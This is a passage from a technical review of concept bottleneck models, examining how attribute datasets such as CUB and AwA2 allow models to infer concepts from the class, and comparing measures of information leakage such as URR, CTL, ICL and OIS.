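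For each pairing of a species and an attribute, they generated 500 pictures and kept the 50 that a vision-language model scored as most likely to show the new attribute. After human checks, they removed unreliable attributes and pairings, leaving 33 species, 32 attributes and 768 pairings. In a separate test, volunteers identified the new attribute correctly in 94.0% of cases.

The concept models did much worse. Only 17 of the new attributes are among the 112 that CBMs normally use, so the third column below covers only those. The fourth column, calculated from the accuracies in the paper, shows how often a model reported the original attribute, which the bird no longer had. The last column gives concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs.

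| Model | Training labels | Reports the new attribute | Reports the removed attribute | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | class-level | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| CBM, joint | class-level | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| CBM, independent | image-level | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| CBM, joint | image-level | 27.1% | 32.9% | 86.0% |
| CEM | class-level | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
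| Separate CBM for each concept | class-level | 0.4% | 0.0% | 79.4% |

The top two class-level CBMs have nearly perfect concept accuracy on CUB, but when an attribute in an image is replaced, they predict the original attribute more often than the new one. This is the most direct evidence that such models infer attributes from the species. For one altered blue jay, a CBM predicted exactly the attributes listed for an ordinary blue jay.

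Every model found the new attribute less than half the time. Bader and colleagues emphasise this result and call it worse than chance, but 50% is a poor baseline because most attributes are absent from most birds, so a sensible model predicts "absent" more often than "present". The comparison between new and removed attributes avoids this problem.

The CEM appears to do best, since it predicts the new attribute much more often than the removed one. However, its concept accuracy on CUB is only 81.3%, compared with 94.9% for the class-level CEM in the audit. The separate CBMs reached 79.4% even though they almost never predicted either attribute on the altered birds. The CEM may therefore have learned the CUB labels poorly, and its advantage on the altered birds may not hold for a well-trained CEM.

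Large vision-language models also had difficulty. They had to choose one option from each group of attributes or answer "none", so random guessing would find the new attribute 9.3% of the time. The best model, EVA-CLIP, found it in 46.8% of cases, compared with 92.4% for people. All six models chose the original attribute in 18% to 27% of cases, two to three times as often as random guessing would.

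Some of the errors may come from the generated pictures, because the CBMs had trained only on photographs. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing species that an existing bird classifier always recognised in generated pictures. That check used birds with their usual attributes and did not test whether CBMs could detect those attributes. Testing the CBMs on generated pictures of unaltered birds would separate the effect of the new attribute from the effect of using a generated picture.

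## AwA2: one attribute list for each animal class

AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) takes its attributes from a table with one row for each of 50 animals and one column for each of 85 attributes. Every photograph of an animal gets that animal's row, so researchers can't compare the animal's standard attributes with what a worker saw in each photograph, as they can on CUB. Most of the ratings behind the table come from psychology research and are at least ten years older than the collection of photographs.

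### A table from psychology

In *Default Probability* (1991), Osherson, Stern and colleagues studied how people judge probabilities when they have no frequencies to rely on. They proposed a model based on similarity between features and compared its predictions with the judgements of undergraduates reasoning about mammals. The feature ratings the researchers collected became the core of AwA2's table.

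Kemp, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2006) reused the ratings in *Learning systems of concepts with an infinite relational model* to test a program that groups animals and features. Notes on their data hosted by the University of Washington describe the ratings as "primarily collected by Osherson et al.", so someone else may have collected some of them.

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) introduced the table to computer vision in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*. They describe it as recording how strongly people associate the attributes with the animals. A high number for "zebra" and "stripes" therefore reflects what people believe about zebras in general. The undergraduates of 1991 judged probabilities rather than rating features, so we can't assume that the numbers are their answers.

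Lampert and colleagues combined the table with photographs to make the original Animals with Attributes dataset. *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), the dataset's page at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), lists 30,475 photographs. The photographs' copyright status prevented the makers from releasing them, so other researchers got only features extracted with older methods and could not try newer networks on the images.

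Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, solved this problem with AwA2. They collected 37,322 new, freely licensed photographs from Flickr, Wikipedia and other public sources, and kept the 50 animals and the attribute table. ISTA (2017) dates the collection to 2016 and offers the same attribute file for both datasets. The classes average 746 photographs, ranging from 100 for the mole to 1,645 for the horse.

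### From ratings to yes-or-no labels

The attributes come in two versions, one with continuous values and one with a yes or no for each animal and attribute. Concept models usually train on the yes-or-no version, which requires a cut-off. Suppose people's ratings for "fierce" are 80 for the tiger and 25 for the otter. A cut-off of 30 would label only the tiger fierce, while a cut-off of 20 would give both animals the same label despite their very different ratings.

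A single cut-off for the whole table, such as the average of all 4,250 ratings, can hide differences between animals on attributes with mostly low ratings. If people rated almost every animal low for "fierce", few would get a "yes", even if some were clearly fiercer than the rest. A separate cut-off for each attribute would preserve more of these differences. ISTA does not state the rule on the dataset's page, but anyone can narrow it down by comparing the two versions of the table. If every rating labelled "yes" is higher than every rating labelled "no", across all attributes, one cut-off could have produced all the labels.

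Xian and colleagues used the continuous values in their own experiments because earlier work had found that the yes-or-no version gave weaker results.

### Recognising an animal without training pictures

Lampert and colleagues wanted to recognise classes that had no training images, a task called zero-shot learning. A network might learn what flippers and hooves look like from some animals, then use an attribute list to recognise others.

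One of their methods, direct attribute prediction (DAP), trains a separate classifier for each attribute. For a new picture *x*, it chooses the class *c* whose row best fits the classifiers' outputs:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \prod_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p(a_m^c \mid x)}{p(a_m^c)}$$

Here $a_m^c$ is the table's value of attribute *m* for class *c*, and *M* is the number of attributes. Dividing by $p(a_m^c)$, the frequency of that value among the training classes, gives more weight to evidence for an unusual value.

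Suppose the candidates are the dolphin and the horse, and the network has trained on neither. In this invented example, 20% of the training classes have flippers and 40% have hooves. For a new picture, the classifiers give a probability of 0.8 for flippers and 0.1 for hooves. The dolphin has flippers and no hooves, so it scores (0.8/0.2) × (0.9/0.6) = 6. The horse scores (0.2/0.8) × (0.1/0.4) = 0.0625, so DAP chooses the dolphin.

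Class-level attributes suit this task. A new animal needs only one row of 85 values, whereas labelling every photograph in AwA2 would require about 3.2 million values. The row should describe a typical member of the class, since the method must recognise dolphins in general. Attributes that a photograph can't show may also help. If animals with a certain build tend to be fierce, a classifier can learn to predict fierceness from build, and the prediction may help separate the candidate classes.

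Xian and colleagues also tested indirect attribute prediction (IAP), which has no attribute classifiers. It estimates how likely the picture is to show each of the *K* training animals and averages their rows accordingly:

$$p(a_m \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(a_m \mid y_k)\,p(y_k \mid x)$$

If IAP gives a dolphin picture a 90% probability of being a "whale" and 10% of being an "otter", it scores the picture 0.9 for any attribute that the whale has and the otter lacks. This is the lookup solution described for CUB, used here by design. On ten unseen AwA2 classes, IAP named the animal correctly 35.9% of the time, compared with 46.1% for DAP and 10% for guessing. A model can therefore have some success with new animals by comparing them with familiar ones, without detecting any attribute separately.

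### Test animals that the encoder already knew

Zero-shot learning requires test classes that are new to the whole system, including its image encoder. Xian and colleagues found that the usual test classes often did not meet this requirement. Their encoder, a ResNet-101, had learned to classify 1,000 kinds of object from labelled ImageNet pictures, including six of the original dataset's ten test animals: the chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus.

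They therefore chose new test classes that were not among the 1,000. The table compares the two splits, with accuracies averaged over the 13 methods they tested.

| Dataset | Usual test classes known to the encoder | Accuracy, usual split | Accuracy, new split |
|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 6 of 10 | 69.3% | 53.0% |
| CUB | 1 of 50 | 45.3% | 44.5% |
| aPY | 7 of 12 | 31.4% | 32.0% |

Every method did worse on the new AwA2 split, by 6.5 to 28.4 percentage points. Results on CUB, which had almost no overlap, hardly changed. One would expect this pattern if the overlap had inflated the earlier results.

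But aPY had about as much overlap as AwA2, and its average did not fall. Changing the test classes also changes how hard they are to tell apart, so the 16-point drop on AwA2 may not be due to the overlap alone. Xian and colleagues give more direct evidence of the overlap's effect. They report that all the methods were more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the others, though some of those classes, such as the giant panda, may be easy to recognise with any encoder. The new split is still the safer choice, and ISTA recommends it for anyone who uses pretrained features.

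When researchers train a concept model on AwA2, they usually split the photographs at random, so every animal class appears in both the training and test sets. This split permits an encoder that was already trained on these animals. Such an encoder makes the animals easy to identify, however, and an animal's class determines all 85 of its concept labels.

### Three animals and four attributes

A small table shows what the labels leave undecided. The entries are simplified and are not taken from AwA2.

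| Animal | Stripes | Paws | Fierce | Plains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Zebra | yes | no | no | yes |
| Dolphin | no | no | no | no |

Stripes and paws together identify the animal, and therefore fix the other two attributes. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no",

$$\text{fierce} = \text{paws}, \qquad \text{plains} = \text{stripes} - \text{paws}$$

A network that accurately detects stripes and paws can therefore get all four concepts right by simple arithmetic on those two outputs, without any evidence of fierceness or open grassland.

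The same trick works in the other direction, because stripes = fierce + plains. A network could predict "stripes" from bared teeth or background grassland without detecting any stripes. If every tiger in the data bared its teeth and every zebra stood on grass, both networks would have perfect concept accuracy.

Only three of the 16 possible combinations occur, so no picture can separate the two explanations as a full grid would. Four yes-or-no labels could carry up to four bits of information, but these carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. AwA2's 85 labels carry at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, because the table has only 50 rows.

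A photograph may also not show every attribute the table lists for its class. A zebra against a concrete zoo wall keeps the label "plains", and a tiger in long grass keeps "paws" even if its feet are hidden. AwA2's download contains the table, the images and extracted features, but no image-level attribute labels like CUB's and no positions of body parts. To test whether a "paws" score depends on the paws, someone would first have to mark where they are.

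### Attributes that a photograph can't show

The attributes "fierce" and "solitary" describe behaviour, and "plains" describes a habitat that may be out of view. We can check whether a model used the wing to predict wing colour, but a photograph of a sleeping tiger has no comparable region for "fierce". A person would recognise the tiger and remember that tigers are fierce, so a model that infers "fierce" from the animal class is not obviously making a mistake.

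Presenting "fierce" as a reason for the model's answer is a problem if the model inferred fierceness from recognising a tiger, because the concept then adds no independent evidence that the animal is a tiger. As on CUB, a person who corrects the "fierce" score will usually have to identify the animal first.

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, provide a concrete example. In one experiment they kept only nine of AwA2's attributes: black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. One of their models learned a formula for each animal, and the formula for the rabbit is approximately

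$$\begin{aligned}\text{rabbit score} ={}& 3.6\,\text{black} + 0.4\,\text{gray} - 2.1\,\text{stripes} - 1.6\,\text{hairless} - 1.7\,\text{flippers} \\ &+ 6.4\,\text{paws} + 2.5\,\text{plains} - 6.1\,\text{fierce} - 8.1\,\text{solitary} - 3.5\end{aligned}$$

"Solitary" has the largest weight. Changing it from "no" to "yes" lowers the rabbit's score by 8.1, more than changing "paws" from "yes" to "no" would. Yet many photographs show a single rabbit, and a person judging "solitary" from such a picture would probably answer "yes".

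Even so, the model predicted the nine concepts with an average accuracy of 99.26%. Their error rates therefore add up to 9 × 0.74, or about 6.7 percentage points. Even if every error were on a single concept, such as "solitary" or "fierce", the model would still have predicted that concept correctly for more than 93% of the images. A model can hardly reach that accuracy by judging an animal's temperament or social life from a still photograph, so it must get much of the answer from the kind of animal shown.

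### Full and incomplete attribute lists

De Santis and colleagues designed their models to make the step from concepts to class more flexible while keeping it readable. An ordinary CBM uses one formula per class for all images. Theirs has several sets of formulas, called experts, and a selector that looks at the image and decides how much weight each expert gets. The predicted probability of animal *y* is the weighted average of the experts' answers:

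$$P(y) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m(x)\,f_m(y;\,c)$$

Here *M* is the number of experts, $w_m(x)$ is the selector's weight for expert *m* on image *x*, and $f_m(y;\,c)$ is expert *m*'s probability for animal *y* given the concepts *c*. With one linear expert, the model is an ordinary CBM.

The researchers randomly split the AwA2 photographs into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They processed them with DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder. The table shows how often each model named the animal correctly, averaged over repeated runs.

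| Model | All 85 attributes | Nine attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network ("black box") | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| CEM | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| One linear expert (CBM) | 97.6% | 74.2% |
| One small neural network as the expert | 97.5% | 74.5% |
| Two linear experts | 97.6% | 97.3% |

With all 85 attributes, the models have nearly the same accuracy. On CUB in the same study, the ordinary network reached 81.7% and the CBM only 68.6%. Because the full AwA2 doesn't separate the two designs as CUB does, matching the ordinary network on it is an easy test for a new method.

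The models' results diverge when the list is reduced to nine attributes. The single linear expert loses more than 23 percentage points. Replacing it with a small neural network barely helps, so the linear formula is not the main limitation. Nine yes-or-no attributes have 512 possible combinations, enough to give each of the 50 animals its own row, but some animals probably share one. Shared rows set a concepts-only limit, as on the filtered grids, because a model restricted to the concepts must give the same answer for all animals with the same row. If all classes were the same size, a limit of 74% would mean 37 distinct rows among the 50 animals. The classes differ in size, so the real number may be different, but the similar results for the two single experts suggest that the limit is close to their accuracy. Neither model appears to have leaked much, since substantial leakage would have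 raised its accuracy above the limit.

A second expert recovers almost all of the lost accuracy. De Santis and colleagues present this as a benefit, saying that multiple experts compensate for incomplete concepts, but the missing information still has to come from the image. If two animals have identical values for all nine attributes, one expert can predict the first animal and the other expert the second, and the selector then uses the image to choose between them.

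A person can read both formulas but can't see why the selector chooses one over the other. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector is a black box. The rise from 74.2% to 97.3% is therefore better understood as measuring how much the model gains by bypassing its concepts, as the CEM does through its vectors.

### What a score of 97.6% leaves open

Concept accuracy on the full list is higher than class accuracy, at 99.54% for the linear experts, or an average of 0.39 wrong attributes out of 85 per image. By the calculation used for CUB, an ordinary classifier with a lookup table would match this if the animals it confused differed in about 16 attributes on average (0.024 × 16/85 ≈ 0.45%). Similar animals might well differ by that much, so near-perfect concept scores do not show whether the model has separate detectors for the attributes.

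Averaging over all images equally can also hide complete failures on small classes. Moles make up less than 0.3% of the photographs, so a model could misidentify every mole and still score 97.6%. Xian and colleagues therefore calculated accuracy for each class before averaging.

Their new split could also serve as a harder test of concept models. A researcher would train the concepts on 40 animals and measure the accuracy of each attribute on the other ten. A model that copied the row of a familiar animal would make errors wherever the new animal differed from it. IAP would be a useful baseline because it only averages the rows of similar animals, and a model with real attribute detectors should beat it. The test would be fairest for visible attributes, because even a perfect detector of visible properties might fail to predict whether an unfamiliar animal lives alone.

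## One leakage experiment run on all four datasets

Concept accuracy, which reaches 99% on AwA2, does not measure what else the concept scores contain. Almudévar and colleagues tried to measure this extra content with a single metric on AwA2, CUB and the two filtered grids. They compared an ordinary network, a CBM, a CEM and their own minimal concept bottleneck model (MCBM), which discourages leakage during training.

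### How the minimal model discourages leakage

The MCBM pulls each concept score towards a fixed target and adds random noise. This limits $I(Z_j;X \mid C_j)$, the information that concept score $Z_j$ contains about the image $X$ beyond the concept $C_j$ itself. Computing this exactly would require knowing how the scores are distributed across all images that share a concept value, such as all red objects, so the MCBM penalises an upper bound instead.

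Suppose the encoder gives image *x* the score $\mu_j(x)$, and the model adds normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$. For each value of the concept, we choose a reference distribution with the same variance, centred on the concept's target $t(c_j)$, which is 3 or −3 for a yes-or-no concept. The bound is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the noisy score and its reference. With equal variances, this is a squared distance:

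$$I(Z_j;X \mid C_j) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{(\mu_j(x) - t(c_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

The result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The bound would be exact if the scores of red objects, taken together, followed the reference distribution, and any mismatch makes the right-hand side larger.

For example, suppose σ is 1 and red objects score 3.2 on purple floors and 2.8 on orange ones. The squared distance from the target is 0.04 in both cases, so the bound is 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits. Without noise, the same two scores would identify the floor colour perfectly and leak a full bit.

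The bound also covers unlabelled nuisance factors, such as a scratch on one of the printed objects in MPI3D. But it is an average over the images used to calculate it, and the scores may be further from their targets on new images. Small deviations also add up across concepts. If the scores for all 14 yes-or-no MPI3D concepts in this experiment missed their targets by 0.2, the combined bound would be about 0.4 bits.

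*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses a related penalty on all the information that the concept layer has about the image, including the concept itself. If half the objects are red, a perfect "red" score contains one bit about the image. Unlike the MCBM's penalty, this one discourages keeping that useful bit, so the other terms in the loss must preserve it.

The MCBM's targets also provide a rule for interventions. To correct "red" from absent to present, a person sets the score to 3, which is a typical score for red objects if training has worked. This avoids the percentile rule that Koh and colleagues used for logits. But even with every concept corrected, a leak-free model can't exceed the concepts-only limit, which is about 30% on the filtered Shapes3D.

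### The uncertainty reduction ratio

To compare nuisance factors with different numbers of values, Almudévar and colleagues divide the leaked information by the factor's entropy. They call the result the uncertainty reduction ratio (URR):

$$\text{URR} = \frac{I(N;Z \mid C)}{H(N)} = \frac{H(N \mid C) - H(N \mid C,Z)}{H(N)}$$

The two probes described earlier, here small neural networks, estimate the two conditional entropies. The first receives only the true concepts, and the second also receives the model's representation.

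On the filtered grids, the concepts are independent of the nuisance factors, so the first entropy is known without a probe. The vertical axis of MPI3D's robot arm has 40 equally common positions, so its entropy is log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits. If the second probe's loss were 4.93 bits, the representation would contain 0.39 bits of information about the axis, and the URR would be 0.39/5.32, or 7.4%.

CUB and AwA2 have no complete list of factors, so the experiment used some of the attributes as concepts and the others as nuisance factors. For example, a model might receive labels for "stripes" but not for "fierce", and a probe would test whether the model's representation reveals fierceness. All these attributes depend on the class, so neither dataset has a labelled nuisance factor that is known to be irrelevant to the task.

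### Information the task doesn't need

The vertical axis of the arm is irrelevant to the object's shape in the filtered MPI3D, so a model gains nothing by encoding it. The table gives the URR for this axis, and the last two columns convert the URR into bits and into the number of equally likely positions that would leave the same uncertainty.

| Model | URR | Leaked information | Equivalent positions left, out of 40 |
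|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 7.4% | 0.39 bits | 30 |
| CEM | 15.5% | 0.82 bits | 23 |
| MCBM | 0% | 0 bits | 40 |

The CBM and CEM both retain some information about the arm, although neither was trained to, but neither comes close to revealing its position. The network that von Kügelgen and colleagues trained with labels predicted this kind of joint angle almost perfectly from the same photographs, so the CBM must discard most of the information about the arm that an encoder could extract. The CBM's 7.4% is far from the worst case, in which a concept unit encodes the whole image.

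The CEM leaks about twice as much as the CBM, which is expected if vectors can hold more unrelated information than single numbers. This leakage is in the CEM's vectors and may not appear in its concept probabilities.

The MCBM's zero is convincing because the model's accuracy also points to an absence of leakage. The most constrained MCBM classified the shape correctly in 24.9% of the MPI3D images, almost exactly the accuracy calculated earlier for a model given only the concepts. The probe tested for information irrelevant to the label, and the accuracy shows that the model wasn't using extra information relevant to it. A stronger probe can detect patterns that a weaker one misses, but the training penalty works against those patterns too.

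### Arm position or visible shape?

The horizontal axis is a relevant nuisance factor, and a high URR for it is harder to interpret. As noted for the filtered grids, an encoder can recognise the shape directly, and the shape reveals something about the arm. The paper does not calculate how much. But the concepts and the axis together determine the shape, so the answer is the uncertainty about the shape that remains once the concepts are known:

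$$I(N;Y \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C,N) = H(Y \mid C)$$

If the filter assigned shapes at random, this is the earlier 2.5 bits. Dividing that by the axis's 5.32 bits gives a URR of 47%. A representation that contained only the concepts and the visible shape would therefore get about this score for the arm's horizontal axis without encoding the arm.

On Shapes3D, the corresponding figure for the floor colour is only about 6%. Treating floor and wall as a single factor with 100 values would raise it to about 30%. The two grids therefore have very different baselines, so we can't directly compare their scores for relevant nuisance factors.

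A score above the baseline would indicate that the representation contains information about the factor itself. A score below it is ambiguous, since a model might encode some of the shape, some of the arm's position or a little of both. Giving the true shape to both probes would separate these cases:

$$I(N;Z \mid C,Y) = H(N \mid C,Y) - H(N \mid C,Y,Z)$$

A representation of only the concepts and the shape would score zero on this measure. The vertical axis needs no such correction, so the scores of 7.4% and 15.5% are the clearer evidence of unnecessary information.

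### Why 1% can be a high score

URR scores are about 1–4% on CUB and AwA2, compared with 15.5% for the CEM on MPI3D. The possible range is different, so the lower scores are not necessarily reassuring.

The highest possible score depends on what the true concepts leave uncertain:

$$\text{URR} \le \frac{H(N \mid C)}{H(N)}$$

The right-hand side is 1 on the filtered grids, but it can be close to 0 on CUB and AwA2, because the concepts may nearly identify the class and the class determines every attribute. In the earlier example of the tiger, zebra and dolphin, "stripes" and "paws" determine "fierce" and "plains", so the URR would be zero even if the representation contained the entire photograph.

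A model can leak everything the measure is able to detect and still get a low positive score. Suppose a dataset has 50 equally common animals, half of them fierce. The chosen concepts give each of 48 animals a unique row, and the other two share a row but differ in fierceness. Knowing the concepts leaves one bit of uncertainty for 2 of the 50 animals and none for the rest, so $H(N \mid C) = 0.04$ bits. Since $H(N) = 1$ bit, the maximum URR is 4%.

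This calculation doesn't establish that the CUB and AwA2 models leaked heavily. Their ceilings depend on the chosen attributes, and the first probe's loss estimates each ceiling. Dividing the leaked information by $H(N \mid C)$ instead of $H(N)$ would put the scores on a common scale, where 100% means that the representation removes all the remaining uncertainty.

The adjusted score would also show how little information there is to measure. In the example, a 0.02-bit drop in log-loss would count as 50%, and a 0.01-bit error in either probe would change that by 25 percentage points. A better remedy is to choose fewer concepts so that the remaining attributes stay uncertain, although training would then reward leakage more strongly.

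The URR also can't detect the lookup solution on CUB. A "black wings" score might encode the species, but if the true values of the other concepts already identify the species, the score adds no information about it. The URR is computed over all the concepts together, whereas a person reading "black wings" expects that one score to describe the wings.

### Agreement with other scores

Almudévar and colleagues also checked whether the URR ranks models in the same order as three established scores. The first is the disentanglement score described for Shapes3D. The second, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures whether two representations place the same images in similar relative positions. The third, the oracle impurity score (OIS), measures whether the representation of one concept predicts other concepts too well.

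The rank correlations were negative for CKA and disentanglement, so models that leaked more tended to have scores that were less aligned with the concepts and less separated from one another. A higher OIS means more impurity, so a positive correlation between OIS and leakage would indicate that the two measures agree.

The scores can rank models in the same order without being interchangeable. Linear CKA between one concept score and one concept is their squared correlation. The imaginary model A from the start of the discussion gave red objects 0.9 or 0.8 and blue objects 0.2 or 0.1, depending on the floor. Its CKA with "red" is 0.98. Model B, whose scores didn't depend on the floor, has a CKA of 1. CKA ranks the two models correctly, but a full bit of leakage lowers it by only 0.02. A researcher who saw only the 0.98 would probably conclude that the concept was free of leakage.

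The OIS has a different weakness. To calculate it, one trains a small network for every ordered pair of concepts to predict concept *j* from the representation of concept *i*. The networks' performance is compared with that of networks given the true value of concept *i*, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). If $\pi(\hat{c},c)$ and $\pi(c,c)$ are the two resulting tables for *k* concepts,

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\lVert \pi(\hat{c},c) - \pi(c,c)\rVert_F$$

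The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. If each AUC difference were off by 0.05 in a random direction, a model with no leakage would still have an OIS of about 0.10.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found this kind of problem in practice. They calculated the OIS for hard CBMs, which round the concepts before predicting the label, and got clearly positive values on every dataset. They argue that the score should be zero because rounding rules out leakage by construction. That is too strong, since a "red" detector that fails only on small objects makes mistakes that carry information about size, even after rounding. The more serious criticism is that repeated calculations for the same model gave very different results.

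### Measuring leakage about the label

Parisini and colleagues proposed two measures of their own. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) asks how much more a predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ reveals about the task label than the true concept does:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i;y) - I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures how much more information two predicted concepts share than the two true concepts do, with a similar normalisation. Both scores are averages over concepts or pairs of concepts, estimated from the distances between neighbouring data points instead of with trained probes.

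The researchers demonstrated the need for such measures with pairs of models that look identical on standard tests. Two CBMs, trained on a version of Shapes3D with concept weights λ of 0.1 and 0.01, both had perfect concept and task accuracy. When the researchers replaced every concept score with the true value, the λ = 0.1 model remained as accurate as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the λ = 0.01 model's accuracy was 67 percentage points below that predictor's. The λ = 0.01 model also had higher CTL and ICL.

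Unusually weak scores, as well as leakage, can cause part of such a fall. A score of 0.55 counts as a correct "yes", but a label predictor trained on scores like that may perform poorly when an intervention replaces 0.55 with 1. Parisini and colleagues nevertheless treat poor performance after interventions as proof of leakage, but accept that good performance does not rule it out.

The experiment used the effect of interventions to compare the leakage measures across many soft and logit CBMs. The table gives some of the correlations between each measure and the loss of accuracy after all concepts are corrected.

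| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, weakly related concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Shapes3D, strongly related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K (skin lesions) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL had a higher correlation than the OIS on all eight datasets in the study. ICL was slightly behind the OIS on three of them, although Parisini and colleagues say that both new measures systematically outperform it. The three measures were nearly equal on Shapes3D, so the new measures' advantage is mostly on the photographs and a small tabular dataset.

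Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a formula closer to the URR, with the label in place of the nuisance factor:

$$I(y;\hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid c,\hat{c})$$

One classifier predicts the label from the true concepts and another from the true and predicted concepts together. Makonnen and colleagues' measure therefore conditions on the true concepts, whereas CTL subtracts their information. If a "red" score lost half its information about redness and gained the same amount of other information about the label, CTL would be zero, but their measure would still detect the gain.

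They tested the leakage estimates on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information entered the concept scores. The estimates correctly fell as leakage decreased, but their reliability depended on the classifier. XGBoost was the most reliable. Small neural networks worked reasonably well with little noise but became erratic in harder settings. In the smallest setting, some estimates were negative, though the true quantity cannot be.

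The probes' confidence matters as well as their accuracy, so Makonnen and colleagues adjust the predicted probabilities to match how often the probe is right. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question. Its log-loss is 0.47 bits if it always gives its answer a probability of 0.9, but 0.68 bits if it is overconfident and gives 0.99. That difference would create 0.21 bits of apparent leakage if the first probe were overconfident, or hide the same amount if the second were. Almudévar and colleagues also used small neural networks as probes, so one should be cautious about differences of a percentage point or two in the URR on CUB and AwA2.

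The measures also test for different things. The next table illustrates this with a model for the filtered Shapes3D, where object colour and scale are the concepts and shape is the label. Each row adds one kind of information to the "red" score.

| Added to the "red" score | URR | CTL | ICL | Makonnen and colleagues | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation, which is irrelevant | yes | no | only if other scores contain it too | no | no |
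| Shape, which is the label | partly, through floor and wall | yes | only if other scores contain it too | yes | hardly |
| Scale, which is another concept | no | only if scale helps predict shape | yes | no | yes |

No column detects all three. ICL can respond to orientation because it compares predicted concepts with each other. If the "red" and "small" scores both encode orientation, they share information that the true concepts do not, even though neither score encodes the other's concept.

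On CUB, the result can depend on the choice of measure. The 112 class-level attributes identify the species, so $H(y \mid c) = 0$ and the measure of Makonnen and colleagues must be zero for every model that uses them all. CTL is calculated for one concept at a time. A single yes-or-no attribute provides at most 1 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 species, so a "black wings" score that encoded the species would be easy to detect. This makes CTL the better test for the lookup solution, though it can't distinguish an encoder that recognised the species from one that found the other attributes one by one.

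### Why models leak

Parisini and colleagues also used the leakage scores to compare possible causes of leakage. They removed a large share of the concepts from each dataset and trained CBMs with weak, medium and strong concept supervision. In 14 of 15 comparisons, models trained on the incomplete list of concepts leaked more. Stronger supervision reduced leakage, but only to a minimum above zero. Increasing it further made the models worse at the task or increased leakage again.

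A label predictor that is too simple also causes leakage. When the label was a nonlinear function of the concepts but the predictor was linear, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons. The encoder can reduce label error by doing the part of the calculation that the predictor can't and encoding the result in the concept scores. Both causes are present in the filtered grids if the label predictor is linear, so some of the leakage there might disappear with a more flexible predictor.

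CEMs behaved differently from CBMs. As supervision increased, their concept probabilities became cleaner, but their vectors contained more information about other concepts. On CUB, Parisini and colleagues also found that the vector for a concept's actual state contained more information about the species than the vector for the opposite state. An intervention always selects the vector for the actual state, so it can improve the prediction partly by adding information about the species. Better accuracy after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that a CEM uses the concept as a person would.

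### The case for allowing leakage

The MCBM avoids leakage, but as a result it recognises the shapes badly. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage altogether. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will usually be too inaccurate for most people to adopt.

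He proposes to allow what he calls benign leakage, which has two conditions. In a model whose representation consists of concept scores and a separate residual *R*, they are

$$I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$$

$$I(Y;\bar{C}_i \mid R,\bar{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

The first, sufficiency, means that the residual contains everything in the image that helps predict the label and is missing from the concepts. The second, localisation, means that the useful information about concept *i* stays in its own score $\bar{C}_i$, the part that an intervention changes. The subscript −*i* refers to all concepts except *i*.

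On the filtered Shapes3D, sufficiency conflicts directly with the aim of the MCBM. The shape is visible, but the concepts contain almost no information about it. A sufficient residual therefore has to supply about 1.98 of the 2 bits that identify the shape, while a minimal model must supply none of them.

Espinosa Zarlenga encourages benign leakage by adding the task loss computed with every concept set to its true value. The label predictor then learns to combine correct concepts with the residual, and training is less likely to make the residual duplicate them. He tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts, comparing a leaky model, a hybrid CBM with 500 unlabelled units beside the concept scores, to an independently trained CBM.

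| | Hybrid CBM with the added loss | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The hybrid model predicted the concepts about as well and the species much better. Correcting its concepts also improved its predictions, unlike in a large hybrid CBM trained without the added loss.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five units with the largest weights for each species in the two models' linear label predictors. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent CBMs that differed only in their random seed. Without the added loss, the overlap was 2.01. He concludes that the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way as the other model, and asks why anyone would call only one of them interpretable.

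The overlap is good evidence that the added loss restores the role of the concepts, but weaker evidence about the role of everything else. Comparing the top five weights ignores the small ones, and five hundred small weights can together affect a prediction more than five large ones. The accuracies suggest that the small weights matter a great deal, since the hybrid model gets about 26 more birds right in every hundred even though its 22 concept scores are no more accurate than the other model's.

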